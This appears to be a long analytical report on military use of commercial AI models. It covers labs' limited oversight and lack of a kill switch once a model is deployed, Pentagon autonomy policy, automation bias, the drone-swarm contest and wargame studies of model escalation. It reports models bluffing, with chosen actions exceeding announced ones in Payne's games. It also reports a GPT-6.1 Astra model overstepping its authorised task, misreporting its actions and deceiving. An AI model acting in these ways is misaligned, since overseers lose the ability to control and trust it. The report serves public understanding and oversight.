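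#### Cut-off

A developer can cut off a customer for a breach only after learning of it. Cutting off access works well when the customer depends on the developer's servers. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude.

In April, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no visibility into Claude after deployment at the Pentagon and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic could withhold the next version or let the contract end, but the installed copy would keep working, as would a copy on a drone. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons therefore depended on the Pentagon and its contractors keeping their word.

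Splitting makes cutting off access a worse choice even where it is possible. If a lab suspects that something in a contractor's platform breaks its policy but can't tell which requests are involved, it would have to stop all of them. That would end the translation of ordinary documents along with the targeting, possibly while soldiers were relying on both.

### The Venezuela raid

On 3 January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that officers had used Claude to target him, according to Straight Arrow News' *Anthropic says military blacklisting was retaliatory in lawsuit filings*. The military accessed Claude through a cloud platform that Palantir supplied, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*.

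These accounts do not explain what Claude produced. It might have summarised reports of Maduro's movements, which is intelligence analysis, or helped choose when and where to seize him, which is closer to recommending a target. Anthropic's terms had long allowed intelligence analysis, but without the text of the Pentagon's version, it is hard to judge whether the terms also allowed help with choosing a target.

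Officials and Anthropic also disagree about what happened afterwards. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude in the raid. The official said the question implied that Anthropic might disapprove, "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot". Michael later gave a similar account of the question.

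Anthropic's spokesperson denied this, saying the company had not talked to the Pentagon about Claude's use in specific operations, or to industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". DeepLearning.AI's newsletter adds that Anthropic executives reportedly expressed concern to Palantir, which told the government.

The two versions may conflict less than they seem to. If someone at Anthropic asked how the system had performed on 3 January, that person could call it a technical question, while the person at Palantir could have heard disapproval. Palantir, the only company that took part in both conversations, does not appear to have published its own account. It is still unclear whether anyone asked about the raid, in what tone, and whether Palantir reported the words or its impression of them.

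Both accounts of the raid suggest fairly clearly that Anthropic had little visibility into how its model was used. According to the official, Anthropic asked another company whether the model had played a part in the widely reported operation, while Anthropic says it did not ask. Neither account suggests that the company learned anything from a refusal, a classifier or a log.

Yet Anthropic's spokesperson also said that government agencies were using Claude "in line with our Usage Policy", which the company had no technical means of checking. In February an unnamed source told Axios they doubted Anthropic's claim that it saw enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use. Two months later, Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no visibility. Both positions could be true if the earlier one referred to regular conversations with customers, but customers choose what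 to mention.

The episode also shows a problem with asking the contractor. If Palantir did pass Anthropic's question to the government, other labs may hesitate to ask their contractors similar questions. It would also be hard to trust a contractor that passes on such questions to tell the lab about the customer's breaches.

### Replacing the lab's model

A contractor that dislikes a lab's terms can try to do without the lab. L3Harris, a large American defence manufacturer, has been fine-tuning open-source models on its own company data, according to an October press release from Palantir (2026). L3Harris now plans to explore building its own models with Palantir, based on Nvidia's open Nemotron models. It wants these models to support systems in the field and to improve hardware such as VAMPIRE, a rocket launcher that fits on the back of a truck.

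As with Llama, the developer of an open model cannot monitor or switch off a copy that a contractor trains further and runs on its own machines. Heidi Wood, L3Harris's chief transformation officer, cited this independence as one attraction, saying the company could "retain critical rights to terms of use".

She also said that L3Harris had needed only a few days to "outperform the frontier labs in our test environment" and had cut costs by 95%. These claims come from a vendor's advertising, and the release does not name the task, the rival models or the scores. The test involved internal company work, not a weapon.

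The claim could still be true of a narrow task. Another customer in the release, the construction company McCarthy, fine-tuned a Nemotron model with only 4 billion parameters to sort questions from building sites. Small models can do well at such work after training on enough labelled examples, but that is little evidence that they could plan a military operation as well as Claude.

A contractor that is no longer bound by a lab's terms can still have safeguards. Tampa General Hospital, for example, fine-tuned Nemotron to check the traffic to its language models against the hospital's own standards on risk and privacy. A defence contractor could build a similar filter, but it would enforce the contractor's own rules or the Pentagon's rather than the lab's. If the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, the contractor would have little reason to object.

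For broader work, the best labs have had an advantage that rivals need time to match. Unnamed insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that rival models might need months to come close to Claude for warfare. Their claim favoured Anthropic, but a senior official had also conceded in February that other labs were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Removing Claude would take at least three months, according to a Defense One estimate cited by ASIS, partly because operators would have to change the data they feed into the models and check that the replacements worked as expected.

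A lab's refusal can therefore delay the military by some months, but the delay probably varies by use. Software that ranks incoming drones does one narrow job, may have to be small enough to run on the device, and can learn from the contractor's own sensor data. An open-weight model may be good enough for that. Drafting a campaign plan from thousands of documents needs much broader ability, so a contractor would lose more by giving up Claude or GPT. If that is right, a lab has the least power to enforce its terms on the software closest to the weapon.

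## What human control over lethal force requires

A lab has little power over the software closest to a weapon, so control there depends mostly on the military's own rules. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's current policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. A weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own once activated counts as autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

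The semi-autonomous category includes weapons whose software finds and tracks objects, draws the operator's attention to them, and times the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. A language model that proposed targets to an officer could therefore be part of a semi-autonomous weapon. If the same model ran in planning software, the directive might not apply, because it covers only weapon systems.

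A target group must be a particular set of targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class, such as any tank of a given model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that this rule does not settle. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, they may still be attacking the group the commander chose, or they may be choosing targets themselves. The weapon would have been semi-autonomous at launch and arguably autonomous on arrival, with no change to its software.

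The standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to both kinds of weapon, but the directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right level depends on where and how the weapon operates. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for revising the directive without clarifying the phrase.

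That criticism is fair, but other provisions give the phrase some meaning. A weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing, and switch its functions on and off. A weapon that chose its own targets within its assigned area might meet these requirements, but it would fail them if it strayed outside that area and kept attacking.

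CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 policy did not require a "human in the loop" and that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 revision did not add this requirement. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the revision, said at its release that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

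### Senior review and its exemptions

The directive's strongest check on autonomous weapons is that three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the military fields it. In the first review, they verify that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and includes a testing plan. In the second, they verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in its data, surroundings or use.

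A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets differ substantially from what officials approved. This rule could matter a great deal for frontier models, because labs replace them several times a year. Officials would have to decide whether a new version of GPT or Claude differs "substantially" from the approved one, and a general benchmark score would not measure how the new version behaves inside a weapon.

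The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to be autonomous;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by striking materiel, meaning equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles by striking materiel;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some jammers.

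Weapons exempt from senior review must still undergo testing and legal review and allow for human judgment. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

The exemption for defending bases would cover many counter-drone systems. It is less clear whether it also covers shooting at a crewed aircraft, because the directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary to define "materiel". OpenAI and Anduril's partnership could raise this question, since their announcement mentioned crewed aircraft among the threats.

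The same weapon can fall into different categories depending on how the military operates it. Anduril's Altius drones can apparently complete a mission alone, and the company has marketed them as supervised by an operator. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final decision to engage, according to Just Security. An army might be able to remove that step just by changing a procedure or software setting. The directive bars commanders from taking a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval, but neither Anduril nor a lab supplying its software would necessarily know if they did.

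Compliance with the Pentagon's AI policies is also uneven. KJZZ reports that congressional auditors surveyed officials on ten military AI projects in 2026, some still at an early stage. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The survey does not prove a breach of the directive, because it covered the wider responsible-AI tenets and included projects that are not weapons. However, the directive relies on the same kind of monitoring.

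### The changes of 2026

On 5 June, Trump ordered that the directive be updated by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) specifies little about what the new version should require beyond respect for the chain of command and consistency with a general policy of faster adoption. No revised text appears to have become public by early December.

The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon that fires by itself while a soldier watches would satisfy that definition. The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on. On this view, military personnel must be in control, and a lab's ability to shut the system off is a vulnerability. This view is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to full discretion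 over its safety stack.

In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if revising its autonomous weapons policy shortened testing or limited human judgment over force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he was worried about unintended harm to Americans and allies.

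The Pentagon's doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, revised in April but not published, gives a better idea of where policy is heading. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter that predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", and that relying on AI alone would raise serious moral and legal problems.

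Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's account and the chapter could both be true, since the official was describing present practice and the chapter concerns the future. But the official described more human control than the directive requires, so the directive would allow the Pentagon to change that practice.

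Hegseth has already shortened the approval process for counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a memo of 28 September called for lawyers to finish reviewing such weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Officials must also grant interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the version of 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

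The department said the September memo did not change the rules on operational use, so the memo probably does not change who may approve a shot. It does make refusing a request more work than granting one, because anyone who refuses must sign an explanation. The urgency is understandable given the recent drone incursions over American bases. But a reviewer with ten days may have little chance of finding a fault that appears only when twenty drones arrive at once.

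### Approving, supervising and setting limits

"Human control" can mean that a person approves each engagement, supervises the weapon and can stop it, or sets limits in advance. People often call the first two "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". The most important practical difference between these two is that, if the person does nothing, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, while a supervised weapon keeps firing.

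When people only set limits in advance, they decide what the weapon may attack, where and for how long, and then might not watch it at all. Such limits are also useful in the other two arrangements. For example, even when a soldier approves each shot, software can prevent the weapon from aiming at anything outside the base's airspace.

The main positions in the dispute accept different forms of control:

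| Position | A person approves each engagement | A person supervises and can stop the weapon | People only set limits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accepts | Appears to accept, since a person oversees the weapon | Refuses, though it would allow automated missile defence |
| OpenAI, under its July principles | Accepts if the judgment is real | Can accept | Can accept if the limits reflect informed human judgment |
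| The Pentagon | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, normally after senior review |
| Signatories of the joint statement | Oppose supplying the model | Oppose | Oppose |
| Senate committee's defence bill | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts only under a special exception |

Anthropic and the Pentagon both accept weapons that choose their own targets under human supervision. They differ mainly over unsupervised weapons and who gets to forbid them. The joint statement's signatories disagree with both, because they doubt that human approval or supervision means much when software has done most of the targeting. Whether they are right depends largely on how much time and information the person approving or supervising has.

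### Twenty-five drones and one operator

In a hypothetical example, a drone flies towards a base at 40 metres a second, and a sensor detects it 2 kilometres away. It will arrive in 50 seconds. If the software needs 10 seconds to classify it, the operator has 40 seconds left, which is enough to look at a camera image, check whether friendly aircraft are in the area and decide.

If 25 drones arrive together and the operator takes them one at a time, he has 40 ÷ 25 = 1.6 seconds for each. He can read a label and press a button in that time, but he can't compare the label with the evidence behind it. This calculation assumes he can use every second before impact. If the defenders must fire while the drones are still 400 metres away, he loses the last 10 seconds and has only 1.2 seconds for each.

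Detecting the drones at 4 kilometres would help somewhat, giving the operator 90 seconds after classification, or 3.6 seconds for each drone. A slower model that took 20 seconds to classify the drones would leave him 1.2 seconds for each. OpenAI and Anduril said they wanted to reduce the burden on operators, but a language model would probably do so only if it saved more time than it used. Adding operators would also help, but giving each drone a 10-second review would take seven of them, each with a separate share of the targets.

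Supervision does not solve the problem, because an operator who wants to veto mistakes still has to examine the same 25 drones in the same 40 seconds. If the weapon fires every 1.6 seconds and he needs five seconds to notice an error and stop the weapon, it will fire about three more times in that time. The ability to stop the weapon is therefore much more useful against a failure that persists, such as a sensor that has started to label birds as drones, than against a single wrong shot.

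Most meaningful review would have to happen before an attack, when the commander has hours. She could limit the weapon to small drones below a certain height and speed, within one sector and for the next six hours. She could close that sector to friendly aircraft, or require the weapon to hold fire on anything that sends a friendly identification signal. Where falling debris might hit houses, she could choose a jammer instead. During the attack, the operator would watch for anything these limits didn't cover. Afterwards, someone would check the recordings before renewing the authority to fire.

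The software could also sort the drones by how uncertain each classification is. Suppose it marks three of the 25 as uncertain. If the operator spends four seconds approving the other 22 as a group, he has 12 seconds for each uncertain one, which might be enough to catch a mistake. This works only if the software's uncertainty ratings are reliable. If it labelled a medical helicopter as a drone with high confidence, the helicopter would be among the 22 approved as a group.

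This is about the most favourable case for automated force, because the targets are machines, the area is small and the danger is immediate. Little of the argument applies to a list of buildings that an army plans to bomb tomorrow. Nobody has to decide about those buildings in 1.6 seconds, so if an officer reviews them that quickly, it is because the army chose to work at that speed.

### Experiments on deference to machines

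Even people with enough time to review a machine's output may defer to it when other evidence should raise doubts, a tendency called automation bias. They may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The first error is a greater risk for people who approve each strike, and the second for people who supervise.

An older experiment shows how much an automated aid can weaken human supervision. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that announced important events. When the aid failed to announce an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

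*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments on simulated decisions to kill, with more than 500 participants in total. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random, and participants could change their answers. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their decision 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

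The participants were not soldiers, and they had good reason to be unsure because the task was designed to be hard. They were also not told that the robot was guessing, and deferring to a second opinion is sensible if it is usually right. The experiment is most useful as evidence of how little people resist a second opinion when they have to judge quickly and are unsure, and the operator with 1.6 seconds is in the same position.

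Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 directive, has also studied this problem as an academic. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), he and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft-identification task. Participants could revise their answers after getting advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little more experience tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

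If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them more deferential than no training. The sample represented the general public, so this is only a hypothesis about soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn also found that task difficulty, people's self-confidence and the description of the adviser affected the results. A vendor's description of its product could therefore influence how hard operators look for its mistakes.

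Even experts with more time can be misled by faulty AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. All the doctors had been trained to use AI, and they had minutes for each case. The study is small, but it is one of the few that test professionals with the kind of model that labs now sell to armed forces.

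Human control also depends on how much effort it takes to disagree with the system. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong ones. A targeting screen that takes one click to approve but requires a written reason to reject would probably have the same effect. Hegseth's counter-drone memo creates a similar imbalance for the officials who approve equipment.

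None of these studies tested trained crews on a real air-defence system, but at least one case from combat is relevant. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen, even though people were in a position to intervene. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had been taught to trust its software.

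Before fielding a weapon, the Pentagon could put false targets into an exercise run at a realistic pace and count how many the operators reject. Their approval would be a real safeguard if they rejected nine in ten, but closer to a formality if they rejected one in ten. The directive already requires a demonstration that the controls and training allow appropriate human judgment, so this test would fit within the existing review.

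### The drone-swarm contest

In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software that lets a commander direct a swarm of drones by voice. The Decoder reports that the contest has five phases over six months, from software development to real-world tests, and that the later phases include target acquisition and engagement. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google all took some part, so the contest is a useful test of whether a lab can limit itself to a safe function within a weapon system.

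Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited its role to turning a commander's speech into digital instructions. The Decoder reports that several defence officials similarly thought generative AI in general should translate commands but not control how the drones behave. This limit makes engineering sense because software can show a commander the translated order before any drone moves.

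Translating spoken orders into instructions for drones can involve choosing a target. Suppose a commander says, "Send the rest to the trucks by the bridge." The model has to determine which drones are "the rest", whether "send" means watch or attack, and which trucks she means. If there are two groups of trucks near the bridge and the model picks one, it has helped to select the target, even though its only task was to process speech. If it interpreted 99% of orders correctly, a commander who gave 200 orders in a day should expect it to misinterpret two.

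The developers could reduce this risk by restricting the model's output to a short list of instructions, such as "move", "hold" and "return", and having separate software reject anything else. The system could also display the chosen trucks on a map and wait for the commander to confirm them. These controls would keep the model's function narrow, but OpenAI's partners would have to build and maintain most of them. Another part of the system might still attack whatever it found after a "move" order, even though OpenAI's component had worked as intended. A lab can therefore limit what its model does in a weapon system, but the contractor largely determines how the rest of the system acts on the model's output.

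Unlike OpenAI, which took a narrower role, SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working together on the entire project. This was a change for Elon Musk, who had earlier argued against making "new tools for killing people", as Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) noted. The wider role involves xAI more directly in the use of force. It also has a safety advantage, since a team that builds both the translator and the swarm software can test what happens when one passes a mistake to the other. OpenAI might not see the results of such tests.

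Anthropic submitted its drone swarm bid while it was negotiating with the Pentagon over its two limits, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The bid could have been consistent with those limits, because a commander who directs a swarm by voice is still overseeing it. Whether that oversight would have met Anthropic's standard depends on what the drones could do between commands. If they could find and attack targets for ten minutes after one spoken order, the commander would have done little more than set the drones' limits in advance.

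Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew on 11 February after its ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). By withdrawing, Google avoided having to distinguish a safe component from the rest of the weapon. Less than three months later, it agreed to supply its general models for any lawful government purpose. Unless the undisclosed terms prohibit it, the Pentagon could ask another company to build the voice interface with Gemini.

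## How language models behave in military and crisis decisions

Turning a commander's speech into drone instructions is a narrow task, but staff could also ask the same model what the commander should do next. Since 2024, researchers have tested how models answer such questions, mostly by placing the models in simulated crises and recording their choices. Some of the results are alarming, though they depend heavily on each test's design.

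### The first experiments, 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models as leaders of imaginary countries: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a base version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. In each game, eight copies of one model ran eight countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. The games began from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers ran each model ten times from each starting point, for a total of 150 games.

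The researchers scored every action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. They added up each country's scores for the turn, then averaged the totals across the eight countries. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the game. From the neutral start, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2% of its actions and the base version of GPT-4 in about 7%.

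A model's average escalation score can be misleading. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Llama 2 averaged 4.4, although GPT-4 never used violence and Llama 2 occasionally launched nuclear strikes. GPT-4 scored higher because it took roughly three times as many actions, and its many mild escalations added up. Rare nuclear strikes matter more than the average score in choosing a model to give military advice.

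The researchers called their study a proof of concept. They gave some countries conflicting goals, which may have encouraged conflict, and did not have people play the same game for comparison.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a wargame. The experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president on a fictional crisis near Taiwan in which Chinese militia boats confront an American carrier group. They first recommended rules for opening fire, including with a new AI-enabled weapon, then planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the same game by simulating a whole team's discussion and decisions, with 80 games for each set-up.

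GPT-3.5 roughly matched the experts' frequency of choice on 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The newer models resembled the experts less, but they were not always more aggressive. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon target automatically. After a cautious first move, the expert teams acted aggressively in the second 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o.

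The simulated team members rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues called "farcical harmony". Telling the models that every member was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change their choices. That is a serious defect if an army wants to use a model to predict how a particular adversary will behave. The researchers designed the game to have no best answer, so the experts' choices are not a standard of correctness.

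### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

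The models often bluffed. Claude did roughly what it had announced in 84% of its low-level actions, but went further than it had announced in most of its actions at higher nuclear levels.

In 95% of games, at least one side crossed the threshold that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. That figure may overstate actual use. His scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike, so a model that only made the threat would seem to count as having crossed the threshold. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing.

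GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it lost to every rival and crossed the tactical level only 17% of the time. In games that ended after a fixed 12 to 20 turns, it crossed that level every time and won six of eight. It also reached strategic nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action, which a rule simulating accidents randomly escalated. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

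Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that he could not separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. In one deadline scenario, leaders were told in the prompt that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, defeat meant the end of the nation's independence. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the threat of destruction as much as to the deadline.

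The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, enough territory won the game, and none of the victory conditions counted civilian deaths. Conceding usually lost territory, and several prompts warned that backing down would bring disaster. Payne found the models' refusal to concede "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but it is less puzzling under these conditions, where a person who only wanted to win might have played much the same way.

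### 380,000 answers on nuclear policy

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these tests, has models choose from fixed options in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, with no game to win. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers work at CSIS, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, which makes Defense Llama and so has a commercial interest in military AI.

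The 9,514 prompts varied the country facing the decision, and some included extra sentences to raise the pressure. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers in total.

Half the scenarios were about escalation. The options were to do nothing forceful, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The share of answers in which a model chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

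The models often contradicted themselves. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1, a setting that allows varied output. A contractor could lower the temperature and probably get more consistent answers, but not necessarily better ones. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

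A model's caution about escalation did not predict its answers on other questions. Claude was among the least forceful in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. An agency that tested a model only on crises could therefore be surprised by its advice on a treaty.

GPT-5.2 took part in both 2026 tests, with very different results. It chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' test, but crossed Payne's tactical level in 64% of its games. This is partly because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a long game. If a model had an independent 2% chance of using them on each turn, it would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). Payne's games lasted roughly 16 turns on average. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how the researchers designed the tests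 and counted the results.

### Why the results vary

#### The wording of the prompt

Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased the share of nuclear choices by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not significantly increase it for the other five models. The language a model reasons in may also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent, who found that some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

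Changing the country being advised had a larger effect. Across all the models, 31% of choices were nuclear when the prompt named North Korea and 10% when it named the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real differences in policy, since the models sometimes mentioned commitments such as China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But an answer that correctly predicts what North Korea would do could still be bad advice.

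#### The actions on offer

A model that must choose from a list cannot ask for more information, consult an ally or send a private message unless the list includes those options. When Jensen and colleagues let models answer "None of the above" on a small sample of prompts, the models did so in 19% of escalation answers. They also did so in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and proposed conditional cooperation each time. The researchers could match most of the models' alternatives to an option already on the list, so the missing choices probably do not overturn the main results, but they make the models look more decisive than they might be in a conversation.

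Lamparth and colleagues found that the models became more aggressive when they had to simulate a discussion before making a choice.

#### The role the model plays

Payne gave each leader a character. One was "unpredictable" and highly tolerant of risk, so it is not surprising that Gemini, playing that leader, described unpredictability as an asset. However, the models kept their distinctive habits whichever leader they played. In a scenario about a test of alliances, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a game between Claude and Gemini in the same scenario reached threats against cities within 16 turns.

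#### The lack of real stakes

Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model may behave differently if the text reads like a game or a test. Rivera and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by telling the models that their actions had real consequences. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. The experts in the Taiwan game were not in danger either, so they are a fairer comparison for the models than leaders in a real crisis. But this comparison cannot show how the experts or the models would act if lives depended on the decision.

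### When a model only summarises or recommends

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and none of these researchers proposes otherwise. Militaries are much more likely to have a model read reports for an officer or suggest options than to let it make that decision. The experiments are more relevant to suggesting options than to reading reports.

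Suppose two officers ask a model how to respond to the same border clash, and one adds that the government must decide by midnight. Payne's results suggest that the officer who mentions the deadline might get a more forceful recommendation, although Payne tested models as leaders, not as advisers. Even if the officers asked identical questions, they might get different answers, and neither would know unless they compared them. An officer could ask the question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and treat differing answers as a warning not to rely on the model.

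A recommendation can also have an effect even when nobody follows it. Jensen and colleagues warn that tools that readily suggest nuclear threats could help make such threats seem normal. An officer can reject the suggestion, but people often defer to software when they are unsure or short of time.

The four experiments provide very little evidence about how accurately models summarise reports, because none measured how often models leave out facts, invent them or drop a source's doubts. How aggressively a model plays a wargame may not predict how accurately it summarises. A summary can mislead even if it recommends nothing. For example, if one of 40 reports on an adversary's missile launchers says they are moving for an exercise planned months ago, a summary that omits this report could make the movement look like preparation for an attack.

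The results also apply only to the model versions the researchers tested. A military product has its own instructions, documents and tools, and its developer may have trained the model differently, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Jensen and colleagues say each such system needs its own evaluation.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent that acts through software tools can cause harm without recommending anything. The clearest recent warning came from GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for ordinary customers. OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved the model's planned October release (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

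In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, and did not always accurately report what it had done. OpenAI also found more deceptive behaviour in this model than in its predecessor. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe. The press accounts, which mostly follow *The Wall Street Journal*, do not give the number of tests or the failure rate.

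The same model had improved at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI planned to investigate why the model had become worse at staying within its limits.

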